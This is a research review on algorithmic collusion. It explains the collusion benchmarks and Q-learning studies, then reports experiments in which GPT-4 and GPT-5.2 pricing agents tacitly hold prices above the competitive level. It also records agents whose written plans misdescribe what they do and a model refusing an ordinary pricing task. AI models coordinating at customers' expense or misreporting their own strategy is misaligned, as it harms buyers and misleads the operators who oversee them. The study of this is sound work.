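# Evaluating whether LLM agents cooperate or collude: measurement, held-out markets and the generalisation of coordination

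## What counts as collusion, and how a market experiment scores it

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set the price of a good. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count showing that by 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. Older pricing software follows fixed rules or learns by trial and error. More recently, firms have begun to set prices with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM pricing agent reads written instructions and a record of past prices and sales, then writes a price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

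When competing sellers all let software set their prices, those prices may settle above the level that competition would produce, although nobody arranged it. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. There is some evidence of it in real markets. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, report a finding by Assad and co-authors that margins at German petrol stations rose by 28% in local markets with two stations once both had adopted pricing software, while stations without a local competitor did not change their prices. Researchers can rarely observe costs and demand in field data, so most work with simulated markets, where they know both and can calculate the competitive price exactly. A high price in such a market is easy to detect but much harder to explain, because several different causes can produce the same price.

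### Cooperation, collusion and agreement

Cooperation is coordination that improves the agents' joint result. Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents and harms someone outside the group, such as their customers or their principal (the person or firm for whom an agent acts). Two delivery agents that divide a town's streets between them cooperate. If they also bill their employer twice for the same street, they collude. The same conduct can be both, and in a market it usually is. For example, two sellers who keep their prices high both profit at their buyers' expense. Whether coordination is collusion therefore depends on whether it harms outsiders, which the agents' behaviour towards each other does not reveal. *A Survey of Collusion Risk in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* lists methods for telling collusion from legitimate cooperation as an open research priority.

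In explicit collusion, firms deal with each other directly and agree on a price or a level of output. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages and make no agreement. Each firm recognises that its profit depends on what the others charge, and prices stay high because each responds to the prices it sees. LLM agents that observe only each other's posted prices can therefore collude only tacitly.

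Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains that American courts read the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, as a ban on agreements to limit competition, and that successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication. He concludes that pricing programs which reach high prices on their own do not break current law. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, disputes this. She argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion between people because no rule could forbid it without producing errors, and that the assumptions behind that tolerance do not hold for algorithms. Whoever is right, the legal test is of little use to an experimenter whose agents cannot communicate, and who must still decide when high prices count as coordination.

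### Two standards

One approach is to judge collusion only by its outcome. Fish and colleagues adopt a definition by Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, on which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes (prices or profits above the competitive level) and no human designed them to do so. The reason to consider only the outcome is that the prices themselves harm buyers, whatever pricing policy or learning algorithm produced them, a point that *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) quotes from another paper by Abada and co-authors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a practical reason that applies to LLMs in particular, which is that nobody can yet identify a model's strategy from its internals, so only the price can be measured. The paper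 points out that authorities likewise act on the conduct of human executives without knowing how they reasoned.

The other answer looks at the strategy. Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. A simple strategy of this kind starts at a high price, stays there as long as every firm has done so, and drops to the competitive price once anybody has undercut. Harrington's argument for the stricter definition is that high prices can arise with no coordination whatever. Firms might, for instance, persuade a government to impose a price floor. (He is also one of the co-authors of the outcome definition, which that group offered because they thought it premature to attempt a precise one.)

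Calvano and colleagues defend the strategy standard with an example from Waltman and Kaymak, who simulated competing firms that chose output by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. The firms restricted output, which raised prices, and Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion. But output fell even further when the algorithms had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. An algorithm without memory cannot punish rivals, so something other than collusion must have kept prices high, most likely a failure to learn what would have been more profitable. Calvano and colleagues think the difference matters for policy, since firms would soon drop software that optimises so badly. Such cases are usually called seeming collusion, after Abada and Lambin (2023), who in *Artificial Intelligence* trace them to imperfect exploration,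 meaning that the algorithms stop trying alternatives too early.

The outcome standard is enough for the buyer, but it is too weak for predicting what the agents will do in the next market. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.70 where competition would give 1.47. If each would answer a price cut with one of its own, the high price will probably survive a rival who tries an occasional discount. If instead neither has discovered that discounts are profitable, one newcomer who experiments may be enough to bring the price down.

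The difficulty with the strategy standard is identifying punishment. The usual test is to force one agent to cut its price and check whether the other retaliates before prices recover. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observe that in such simulations a price *rise* also sets off a price war, and that algorithms sometimes settle on outcomes worse than competition and punish departures from those too. A price war after a cut is therefore weaker evidence of a collusive scheme than it looks. The test can also miss high prices sustained without punishment, which *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves is possible for Q-learning firms.

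Some theorists avoid the search by defining *non*-collusive behaviour instead. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes work by Hartline, Long and Zhang and by Chassang and Ortner, who require each algorithm to have little regret, meaning that, in hindsight, it could not have earned much more by systematically replacing one of its prices with another. If every algorithm in the market meets this condition, prices end up competitive. Sellers who collude and sellers who merely failed to learn would both fail this criterion, so it does not distinguish them.

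### A market with two sellers

Most of the experiments use one standard market, the repeated Bertrand duopoly, in which two firms sell similar products and set their own prices. In each period, both firms choose a price at the same time, customers respond, and each firm learns both prices and its own profit.

Customers follow a logit rule, under which each product attracts a share of buyers that depends on its quality and price relative to the alternatives. One alternative is to buy nothing, which economists call the outside option. Write A₁ for the pull of the first firm's offer, A₂ for the second's and A₀ for that of buying nothing. The first firm's share of all potential customers is then

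q₁ = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + A₀), where A₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ), A₂ = exp((a − p₂)/μ) and A₀ = exp(a₀/μ).

Here a is quality, p₁ and p₂ are the prices, a₀ is the value of the outside option, and μ measures how different customers consider the products. When μ is close to zero, the products are near-perfect substitutes and a firm can win almost every customer with a tiny discount. Profit is the margin times the share, (p₁ − c) × q₁, where c is the cost of a unit. Calvano and colleagues set a = 2, c = 1, μ = 0.25 and a₀ = 0, and Fish and colleagues and Keppo and colleagues adopted these values. Since a₀ is zero, A₀ equals 1.

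The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price in a single period. A firm that raises its price slightly earns more from each customer it keeps and loses some customers to the rival or to the outside option. The two effects cancel when

p − c = μ / (1 − q).

When both firms charge 1.473, each serves 47.1% of potential customers, and 0.25 / 0.529 gives the expected margin of 0.473. Each firm's profit is 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223. The Nash price is well above cost because the products differ a little, so each firm has some customers who prefer its product.

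The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. Such an owner loses sales only when customers buy neither product, not when they switch between the two, so the condition becomes p − c = μ / (1 − q₁ − q₂). The solution is a price of 1.925, at which each product sells to 36.5% of potential customers and earns 0.337.

At that price each firm has a strong reason to cheat. If the rival stays at 1.925, a firm's best reply is to charge about 1.66. It then serves 62% of potential customers and earns 0.412 for the period, while the rival falls to 0.201, less than under competition. In a single period, then, the monopoly price cannot last. In a repeated market it can. Let the rival respond to a cut by charging the Nash price for ever after. Cheating gains 0.412 − 0.337 = 0.075 once and costs 0.337 − 0.223 = 0.114 in every later period. Whether that is worth it depends on the discount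 factor δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping to the high price pays if

δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.337) / (0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.4,

which matches the threshold that Calvano and colleagues give for this market. The patient agents of Keppo and colleagues have instructions to use 0.95, far above it. This is an instance of what game theorists call the folk theorem: sufficiently patient players can sustain many outcomes as equilibria of the repeated game, including ones that no single round would support. It is also why researchers take the *one-period* Nash price as their zero. In the repeated game a high price may itself be an equilibrium.

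### Reading the profit gain index

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues place profit on a scale between the two benchmarks:

profit gain index = (profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

On the profit gain index, 0 is competitive profit and 1 is full monopoly profit. The same scale can be built for prices, but it gives different values. If both firms charge 1.70, each offer has a pull of exp(0.30/0.25) = 3.32, each firm's share is 3.32 / 7.64 = 0.435, and its profit is 0.70 × 0.435 = 0.304. The price is halfway from Nash to monopoly, but the profit gain index is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.71.

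| Prices of the two firms | Profit of each | Potential customers who buy | Position on the price scale | Profit gain index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.473 and 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 and 1.70 | 0.304 | 87% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.74 and 1.74 | 0.314 | 85% | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 1.925 and 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 2.10 and 2.10 | 0.315 | 57% | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 1.66 and 1.925 | 0.412 and 0.201 | 84% | 0.71 (average) | 0.73 (average) |

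The scales differ because profit rises steeply near the Nash price and flattens near the monopoly price, so the first price increases above Nash bring most of the extra profit. A third measure, the percentage by which prices exceed the Nash price, can make the same result look milder still. Keppo and colleagues find that two patient LLM agents settle at an average price of 1.80, which they report as 22% above the competitive level. The monopoly price is only 31% above that level. The agents' average price scores 0.73 on the price scale, and if both firms charge it, the profit gain index is 0.91.

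The profit index falls again when prices rise above the monopoly price. Two firms charging 2.10 score 0.80, the same as two firms charging 1.74, although at 2.10 far fewer customers buy and those who do pay much more. A profit index alone would therefore understate what buyers lose. This matters for LLM agents because Fish and colleagues observed some prices above the monopoly level, with profits close to the maximum.

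The last row of the table shows most clearly how the index can mislead. One firm is exploiting the other, which is far from coordination, yet their average profit gives a score of 0.73, slightly higher than when both firms hold their price at 1.70. The average doesn't show how the profit is split, so a careful experiment reports each firm's profit separately, or at least shows that their prices stay close together.

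A score slightly above zero may reflect the limited choice of prices rather than collusion. The agents of Calvano and colleagues could choose only from a grid of 15 prices, and picking the grid price just above Nash would have given them a score of about 0.12. The Nash and monopoly benchmarks also change with demand and the number of sellers. A price of 1.70 that counts as half-collusive in this market might be competitive in another, so an experimenter who changes the market has to recalculate both benchmarks.

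### Five explanations for the same high price

Suppose two LLM agents score 0.8 in run after run. They may be using a strategy of reward and punishment. If so, prices should dip and then recover after a forced price cut, and they should fall when the agents lose their memory or stop valuing future profit, because either change makes punishment pointless.

Agents that set high prices may have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable, rather than learned to collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, report that learning algorithms sometimes arrive at high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, modelled two pricing algorithms with no means of explicit or implicit collusion, and the algorithms still repeatedly returned to the joint monopoly outcome. These results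 concern simpler algorithms than LLMs, but they establish that a high score can arise without a collusive strategy, so the burden of proof is on anyone who claims there is one.

High prices may also come from a default that the agents share because they are copies of one model. Bichler and colleagues tested a family of simple learning algorithms and saw lasting high prices mainly when all sellers ran the same version of an algorithm called UCB, which always tries the price with the most optimistic profit estimate. When they mixed UCB with other algorithms, prices went quickly to the Nash level. *Artificial Collusion*, an analysis of Q-learning, similarly criticises earlier experiments for having all competitors commit to the same algorithm. Two agents built on the same LLM, with the same instructions, are at least as alike as two copies of UCB. The obvious check is to replace one of them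 with a different model, but a fall in prices would fit both explanations, because agents that sustain high prices through punishment also need a rival that can understand the punishment.

Unlike a learning algorithm that starts from scratch, an LLM can arrive at high prices by drawing on what people have written about markets. Keppo and colleagues note that the training text includes textbook treatments of competition and oligopoly. It may well include the standard market too, since many papers use the same four parameters and the resulting prices of about 1.47 and 1.92 have been published. An agent could then be recognising the exercise, in which case new wording or new numbers should weaken the effect. Fish and colleagues multiply all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 because they see no reason to assume that an LLM is indifferent to the unit of currency. This also makes the published prices less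 useful to a model that has seen them.

Finally, the instructions may favour high prices without mentioning collusion. Fish and colleagues changed a few innocuous-looking phrases and got markedly different prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found an effect in the same direction with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices were less close to monopoly levels. Part of what looks like the agents' disposition may therefore come from how the prompt was written.

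More than one of these causes can operate at once, so experimenters vary one thing at a time to separate them. A held-out market is one kept out of training or prompt optimisation and used only to test whether the behaviour carries over. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, takes agents whose strategic guidance was revised by an optimiser and tests them in markets with different demand parameters. A baseline is the condition with which a result is compared, and in the same experiments it is agents with no extra guidance. If the baseline price is already above the Nash price, only the difference between the baseline price and the optimised agents' price can be attributed to the optimiser.

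A run is one complete play of the experiment from a fresh start. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so repetitions with different seeds differ only by chance. Fish and colleagues played 21 runs of 300 periods with each version of their instructions. That makes 6,300 periods per version but only 21 independent observations, because every price in a run depends on the prices before it. The two sellers in a run also react to each other, so Fish and colleagues used one seller from each run when they tested the price difference.

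## Q-learning pricing agents tested outside the markets they were trained in

The experiments on LLM pricing agents took their market, profit index and most of their tests from earlier work on Q-learning, a much simpler technique. A Q-learning agent has no language, so it cannot recognise a textbook exercise or pick up a hint from its instructions. The remaining explanations for high prices are a strategy, a failure to learn, or an accidental fit between similar algorithms. That simplicity is the main reason to study Q-learning, since Bichler and colleagues find no evidence that it is widely used in real pricing.

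### How a Q-learning agent sets a price

A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimated profits. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, each row is a possible pair of prices in the previous period, and each column is a price the agent could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates the discounted profit the agent will earn if it charges that price in that situation and then chooses the price with the highest Q-value in every later period.

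In each period the agent finds the row for last period's prices and usually charges the price with the highest value. Occasionally it picks a price at random instead, which is called exploration. It then observes its profit π and the new pair of prices, and corrects the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (π + δ × best value in the next row).

Here α is the learning rate, 0.15 in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period and do so again, earning 0.322 each. If the agent's cell held 6.00, the highest value in its row, the new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.322 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.003. After enough repetitions the cell approaches 6.44, the value of earning 0.322 in every period at this discount factor.

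Suppose the agent tries 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78. It earns more, 0.353, but starts the next period in a different row of its table. If the rival tends to answer a cut with a low price of its own, profits from that row are poor. The row's values then fall, which lowers the value in the cell for the cut. The agent can learn in this way that undercutting does not pay, although nothing in its table represents a rival or a threat.

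Exploration declines on a fixed schedule. In the same experiment, an agent still chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% of the time after a million. It visits each cell about 20 times through random choice alone.

### The forced price cut

No theorem guarantees that two Q-learning agents will converge, because each is learning about a rival that keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore let them play until neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions met this criterion, after about 400,000 to several million periods. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 sessions for each, the average profit gain index lay between 0.70 and 0.90. In the experiment they examine most closely, it was 0.85. A little over a quarter of those sessions ended with both firms charging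 the same constant price, while in the rest the two prices differed or moved in cycles.

Calvano and colleagues used the forced-deviation test to find out what kept prices up. Once prices had settled, they made one agent switch for a single period to the price that would earn it the most in the short run. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices gradually climbed back to their old level. They read this as a temporary punishment followed by a return to cooperation.

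Other evidence supported that reading. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16, barely above the 0.12 that the price grid alone can produce. Agents with no memory of past prices also earned only slightly more than the grid alone can produce. In about half of the sessions, each agent's strategy was a best reply to the other's along the path of play. The average loss from not playing the best reply was 0.2%. On this evidence, the high prices were not due to a failure to optimise.

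### New rivals and new costs

This evidence on punishment all comes from pairs of agents that had trained together. A firm would more likely train its software offline, where costly experiments do no harm, and then release it against competitors it has never trained against. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, designed an experiment around this difference.

A context is a training situation defined by a random seed and a cost level. The study used eight cost levels from 1.0 to 1.7 and raised product quality along with cost, so that Nash and monopoly profits stayed the same and only the prices that yield them changed. The Nash price rises from 1.47 at a cost of 1.0 to 2.17 at a cost of 1.7. The agents chose from 20 prices spanning the whole range, and the published training results cover 250 sessions at each cost level. In training, the pairs looked thoroughly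 collusive, because the index was high and, when one agent was forced to cut its price, the other punished it before prices gradually recovered.

Eschenbaum and colleagues took one agent from each of two training sessions, switched off exploration, and had the pair play from randomly chosen starting prices. In the basic version of the test, they also froze the Q-tables, so each agent could use only what it had already learned.

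| Rival | Learning | When measured | Profit gain index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training partner | completed | after prices settled | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| New rival, same cost | off | first 1,000 periods | about 0 on average |
| New rival, same cost | off | after prices settled again | about 0 on average |
| New rival, same cost | on | first 1,000 periods | somewhat above 0 |
| New rival, same cost | on | after prices settled again | relatively high |
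| New rival, different cost | off | first 1,000 periods | 72% below training, on average |
| New rival, different cost | on | after prices settled again | 0.65 to 0.88 for each firm |

Coordination disappeared when agents faced a new partner, even though the market was identical and the partner had been trained in the same way. It did not return with more time unless the agents resumed learning. Relearning restored high profits, but Eschenbaum and colleagues judge it too slow to be practical. Oddly, the breakdown was most severe when the rivals' costs were equal or nearly equal. The index fell less when costs were further apart, mostly because the low-cost firm made large profits, which is closer to one firm exploiting another than to coordination.

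Calvano and colleagues had already seen something similar. When they re-matched agents that went on learning, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before it partly recovered. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, have since repeated the frozen version on a larger scale, with 1,024 trained pairs and 2,000 random re-matchings. They score prices instead of profits, and on that scale the average fell from 0.669 to 0.134. (If both firms charge the average price of the original pairs, about 1.78, the profit gain index is 0.87, so the starting points of the two studies agree.)

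Eschenbaum and colleagues average the index over seeds, so an average of zero does not mean that every new pair plays the Nash price. In some of their examples, the same two agents can end up at several different prices depending on where they started. In the re-matchings of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, some prices clustered at the bottom of the permitted range and others were scattered in a band above it. The average was near the Nash price even though the agents had not learned to compete.

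### What it means to overfit to a rival

A model overfits when it adapts to peculiarities of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. For these agents, the training data are the prices that one particular partner charged.

Eschenbaum and colleagues compare two pairs that differed only in their seed and had settled on the same high price. After a forced price cut, each pair returned to that price through a different sequence of prices. An agent's table is reliable only for the situations that it and its partner kept visiting as exploration faded, and most other cells are based on a few early visits. If an agent from one pair is matched with an agent from the other, its first step back towards the high price may create a situation that the second agent rarely encountered in training. The second agent's response is then close to arbitrary, and the two move to some other price. Lopes de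 Moraes and De Losso found that matching agents from pairs that had settled on the same price did not help; the score was 0.138, and the agents still lacked a common way of returning to that price.

If the problem is too little experience, giving the agents more situations to learn about in the same training time should weaken coordination even between agents that had trained together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the average score of such pairs fell from 0.64 to 0.23 when the agents had 200 prices to choose from instead of 15.

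Eschenbaum and colleagues also tried giving the agents less to observe, so that each saw only its own last price and not its rival's. In training, the index was high only at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones. But agents reached virtually the same index with an unfamiliar rival as they had in training. The available prices do not explain the result, because at high cost most of them are below the Nash price and an agent that picks at random loses money.

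They call this robust collusion and attribute it to simpler patterns that are less specific to one partner. A more direct explanation is that once its table is frozen, an agent that sees only its own last price will charge a sequence of prices that depends only on its own starting price, so a new rival cannot disturb it. The agent also cannot respond to a price cut, so a competitor could undercut it indefinitely. The agents therefore carried over only a habit of charging high prices, which satisfies the outcome standard for collusion but not the strategy standard.

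The finding still matters for regulators. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the danger may lie in firms coordinating how they design their algorithms, before any of them sets a price. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) support this view in *Beyond Human Intervention*, observing that the standard experiments give both agents identical learning parameters, and that it is hard for all agents to earn supracompetitive profits when the parameters differ. Researchers later adopted the same separation of training from testing to study LLM agents in held-out markets.

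### High prices between agents that cannot punish

Theorists have worked out several ways in which agents that cannot punish may still arrive at high prices.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies Q-learning agents without memory in an investment game. Two players each have two dollars and decide whether to put them into a pool. The pool grows by a factor *g* between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Each player does better by keeping the money whatever the other does, but both are better off if both invest than if neither does. Each agent maintains only two estimates, the value of investing and the value of keeping. When *g* is large, the agents invest most of the time.

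This happens because each agent updates only its estimate for the action it just took. While both invest, investing looks good. Then one agent explores, finds that keeping earns more, and switches, and the other soon does the same. Both now earn little, and their estimates for keeping fall fast because they keep in almost every period. Their estimates for investing hardly move and still reflect the time when both invested. Investing soon looks better to both agents at about the same time, and they return to it together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. In their continuous-time approximation, with both agents starting from the same estimates, it can persist if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*), which is 0.18 for *g* = 1.2 and 0.67 for *g* = 1.8. It disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

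Bandit algorithms, which are simpler still, record the average payoff of each action and balance trying actions out against repeating the best one. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, had two of them choose between a high and a low price, without any information that a competitor existed. The outcome depended on how much randomness the algorithms contained. Two copies of a deterministic algorithm always ended up at the high price. If they start alike, they always make the same choice, so each records payoffs only for "both high" and "both low", and never for undercutting. Of those two, "both high" pays more. Agents that keep exploring at a constant rate never colluded in the long run, while agents whose randomness dies away sometimes did. The result for constant exploration seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza. One difference is that these bandits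 average over their whole history, whereas Q-learning with a fixed learning rate gives older payoffs less and less weight.

The firms modelled by Cho and Williams observe their rival but care only about the current period, so no future punishment could influence them. Each firm estimates from past data how its rival's price moves with its own. Sales are A − B × own price + C × rival's price, and costs are zero. If a firm believes that its rival matches every price change one for one, it expects sales of A − (B − C) × own price, and its best price is A / (2(B − C)), which is the monopoly price. Such a belief can arise by accident. Random shocks occasionally push both prices up together, and each firm picks up the correlation in its data and raises its price, which strengthens the correlation. Near the monopoly price this feedback stops, and independent shocks pull prices back down in a decline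 that looks like a price war between former colluders.

These models do not show what Calvano and colleagues' agents were doing, because those agents saw their rival's price and valued future profits. They also lost most of their extra profit when they had no memory or placed no value on future profits.

### Punishment or mere return?

Much therefore depends on the forced-deviation test, which critics argue proves too little. Once the Q-tables are frozen, each pair of prices determines the next. The market of Calvano and colleagues has only 225 possible pairs, so the sequence of prices must eventually repeat. If all 225 lead to the same resting point, prices will return to it after any disturbance, whether or not either agent punishes deviations.

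Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a single resting point of this kind, either a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle, in 914 of their 1,024 pairs. They reproduced the classic pattern after a forced price cut, with the rival lowering its price in 1,013 pairs and prices returning in 1,006. But when they forced one agent to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price, in 960 pairs, and prices again returned. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same reaction to price rises. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested tables filled with random numbers. Prices returned in 70% of these trials, against 99% for trained agents, and took 14 periods on average instead of 5. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but a small table often produces it without training.

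The agents' reaction to price rises does not refute the punishment reading, because a strategy could in theory punish every departure, including upward ones. The more important test is whether an agent profits by departing from the high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm Calvano and colleagues' result for a one-period price cut: it loses money in 92% of pairs, with an average immediate gain of 0.035 and a later discounted loss of 0.208. They then calculated each agent's best plan against its partner's frozen Q-table, including plans that keep deviating. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than not deviating, and both agents were already playing their best reply in only one pair.

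That is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that half of their sessions were in equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation covered only a single changed price followed by a return to the old policy. Their own training also differed in that it stopped after two million periods, whether or not the agents had settled. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan was smaller but still 10.4%, though five pairs are very few. Defenders of the punishment reading can also reply that no pricing algorithm computes the perfect plan against its rival, so deterring simple discounts may be enough to sustain high prices in practice.

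Newer algorithms provide some support for the defenders. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic to train agents that can charge any price. In this method, one learned function sets the price and another estimates its value. The agents could reach collusive outcomes within 50,000 periods. In 36% of simulations, learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the rest, a deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent. These agents have no small table to force prices back, but the test again covers only one-period deviations, which were also unprofitable in the Q-learning pairs.

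*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, August 2026) separates the mechanisms by changing when firms update their prices. In most earlier experiments, both firms reset their prices simultaneously. Here, each firm resets its price at random times, and the experimenters control how often the two updates coincide. Agents without memory, which depend on spontaneous coupling, colluded only when updates coincided often. In one demonstration, they cooperated for 100,000 simultaneous updates and stopped soon after the timing became independent. An agent's attempt to return to the high price fails if the other agent's low price is still in force.

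When agents could see their rival's current price, however, their index stayed very high even if their updates never coincided, so coupling of this kind is unlikely to have sustained it. When they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, prices were again high only if updates often coincided.

Conjeaud and colleagues also tested whether prices might return after a cut for no particular reason. They recorded how trained and untrained agents reacted to forced price cuts, then used a clustering algorithm to group the reactions without labels showing which agents were trained. When agents could see the current price, the algorithm consistently identified a distinct pattern among the trained ones, a cut followed by a return. The evidence is modest, with ten training runs at each timing setting, but it indicates that the reaction is learned. Conjeaud and colleagues take this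 as evidence of a reward–punishment scheme. However, they forced only price cuts. The trained pairs studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also differed clearly from random pairs, yet they reacted to a price rise much as they did to a cut.

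## LLM duopoly pricing and the effect of the instructions

An LLM pricing agent needs no training in the market where it works, and it has no Q-table for researchers to freeze and search for best replies. Researchers can instead examine the instructions a person wrote for the agent and the notes the agent writes for itself. Fish and colleagues experimented with both. They ran their main experiments on GPT-4 in late 2023 and 2024. The August 2026 version of their paper adds a partial repeat on GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released two years after the main experiments.

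### What each agent sees and writes

In every period, each agent receives one long message. It begins with the instructions, followed by the cost of a unit and the stated maximum price any customer would pay. It then includes two files of the agent's own notes, one for plans and one for insights, and a record of the last 100 periods with both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. The agent writes down its observations, rewrites both files and sets a price. The notes and market record are its only memory of earlier periods. The message doesn't include the demand formula or disclose that the rival is a program, and the two agents can exchange only prices.

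Fish and colleagues print a sample message from the tenth period of one market, with instructions slightly different from those of the main experiment. The two firms opened at 1.50 and 3.75, but by period 8 both charged 1.85, and in period 9 both charged 1.80. Q-learning agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to converge like this. The agent's written plan was to "continue" pricing 0.25 to 0.50 below its rival, although it had not undercut the rival in the last four periods. An agent's writing is therefore not a reliable guide to its behaviour.

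The notes do affect prices, however. Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested five models, each as the only seller, and only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Two of the three runs with Claude 2.1 ended because the model refused to set prices. In a later test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, and in 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased them after each period.

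### Two endings for the same instructions

Fish and colleagues gave all agents in the main experiment the same opening text, with instructions to help a user set a price and to make the user's long-run profit the top priority. They then added one of two endings. In P1, they told the agent to explore many pricing strategies but to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". In P2, they also asked for exploration, "including possibly risky or aggressive options", added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and told the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident. Neither text mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

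Over the last 50 periods, GPT-4 agents with P2 charged 1.689 on average, about halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and had a profit gain index of 0.55. With P1, prices were substantially higher and sometimes passed the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues compared the two groups with Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances, and found significant differences in prices (p < 0.00001) and total profit (p < 0.05). Both groups used the same model in the same market, so the wording of the instructions caused the difference.

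It is harder to say which words caused the difference, because P2 adds a fact about demand, permission to take risks and a condition for settling down, and the experiment varies all three together. To test whether the fact about demand was new to the agents, Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more. Agents with either text answered yes in 20 out of 20 samples. P1 agents evidently had the information already, but P2 may still have had an effect by drawing attention to it.

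The wording effect persisted when demand fluctuated randomly. When a P1 agent faced a P2 agent, both still charged more than the Nash price, but the P1 agent charged more than its rival and earned less. It also charged less than P1 agents did against each other, which could be punishment or just a sensible reaction to a cheaper competitor.

In repeated first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, whether agents reached collusive or competitive results depended on the wording of their instructions. Agents reminded that lower bids cost less earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%, close to the competitive result of zero.

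A third pricing text, P3, replaced the top priority in P2 with a statement that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Impatience should lower prices that depend on a fear of punishment, but the average over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as with P2. This is only weak evidence that punishment does not sustain the prices, because the text did not specify how much to prefer earlier profit, and an agent with a mild preference would still have a discount factor far above the 0.4 that sustains the monopoly price. Agents with P3 were 1.7 times as likely as P2 agents to discuss price wars in their plans. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model write more about it.

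Fish and colleagues repeated only P1 on GPT-5.2, so their evidence on wording still comes from the older model. In 21 runs from February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit gain index was 0.43. Two firms that both held their price at 1.79 would score 0.89, so prices must have varied widely. The median price was lower than the average, at 1.72, and the median profit index was higher, at 0.60, so some markets probably settled well above the monopoly price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran eight more markets with GPT-5.2 and the same protocol and found a similar pattern, with an average price above the monopoly level and a profit index of only 0.27. The newer model still charges supracompetitive prices with P1, but part of the excess harms the sellers as well as their customers.

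### Replacing an agent's plan

To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues searched the plans from the main experiment for the phrases "price war" and "pricing war", which occur in 239 of 88,419 sentences. By a measure of similarity in meaning, 221 of these sentences were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and P1 agents wrote 60% of the 221.

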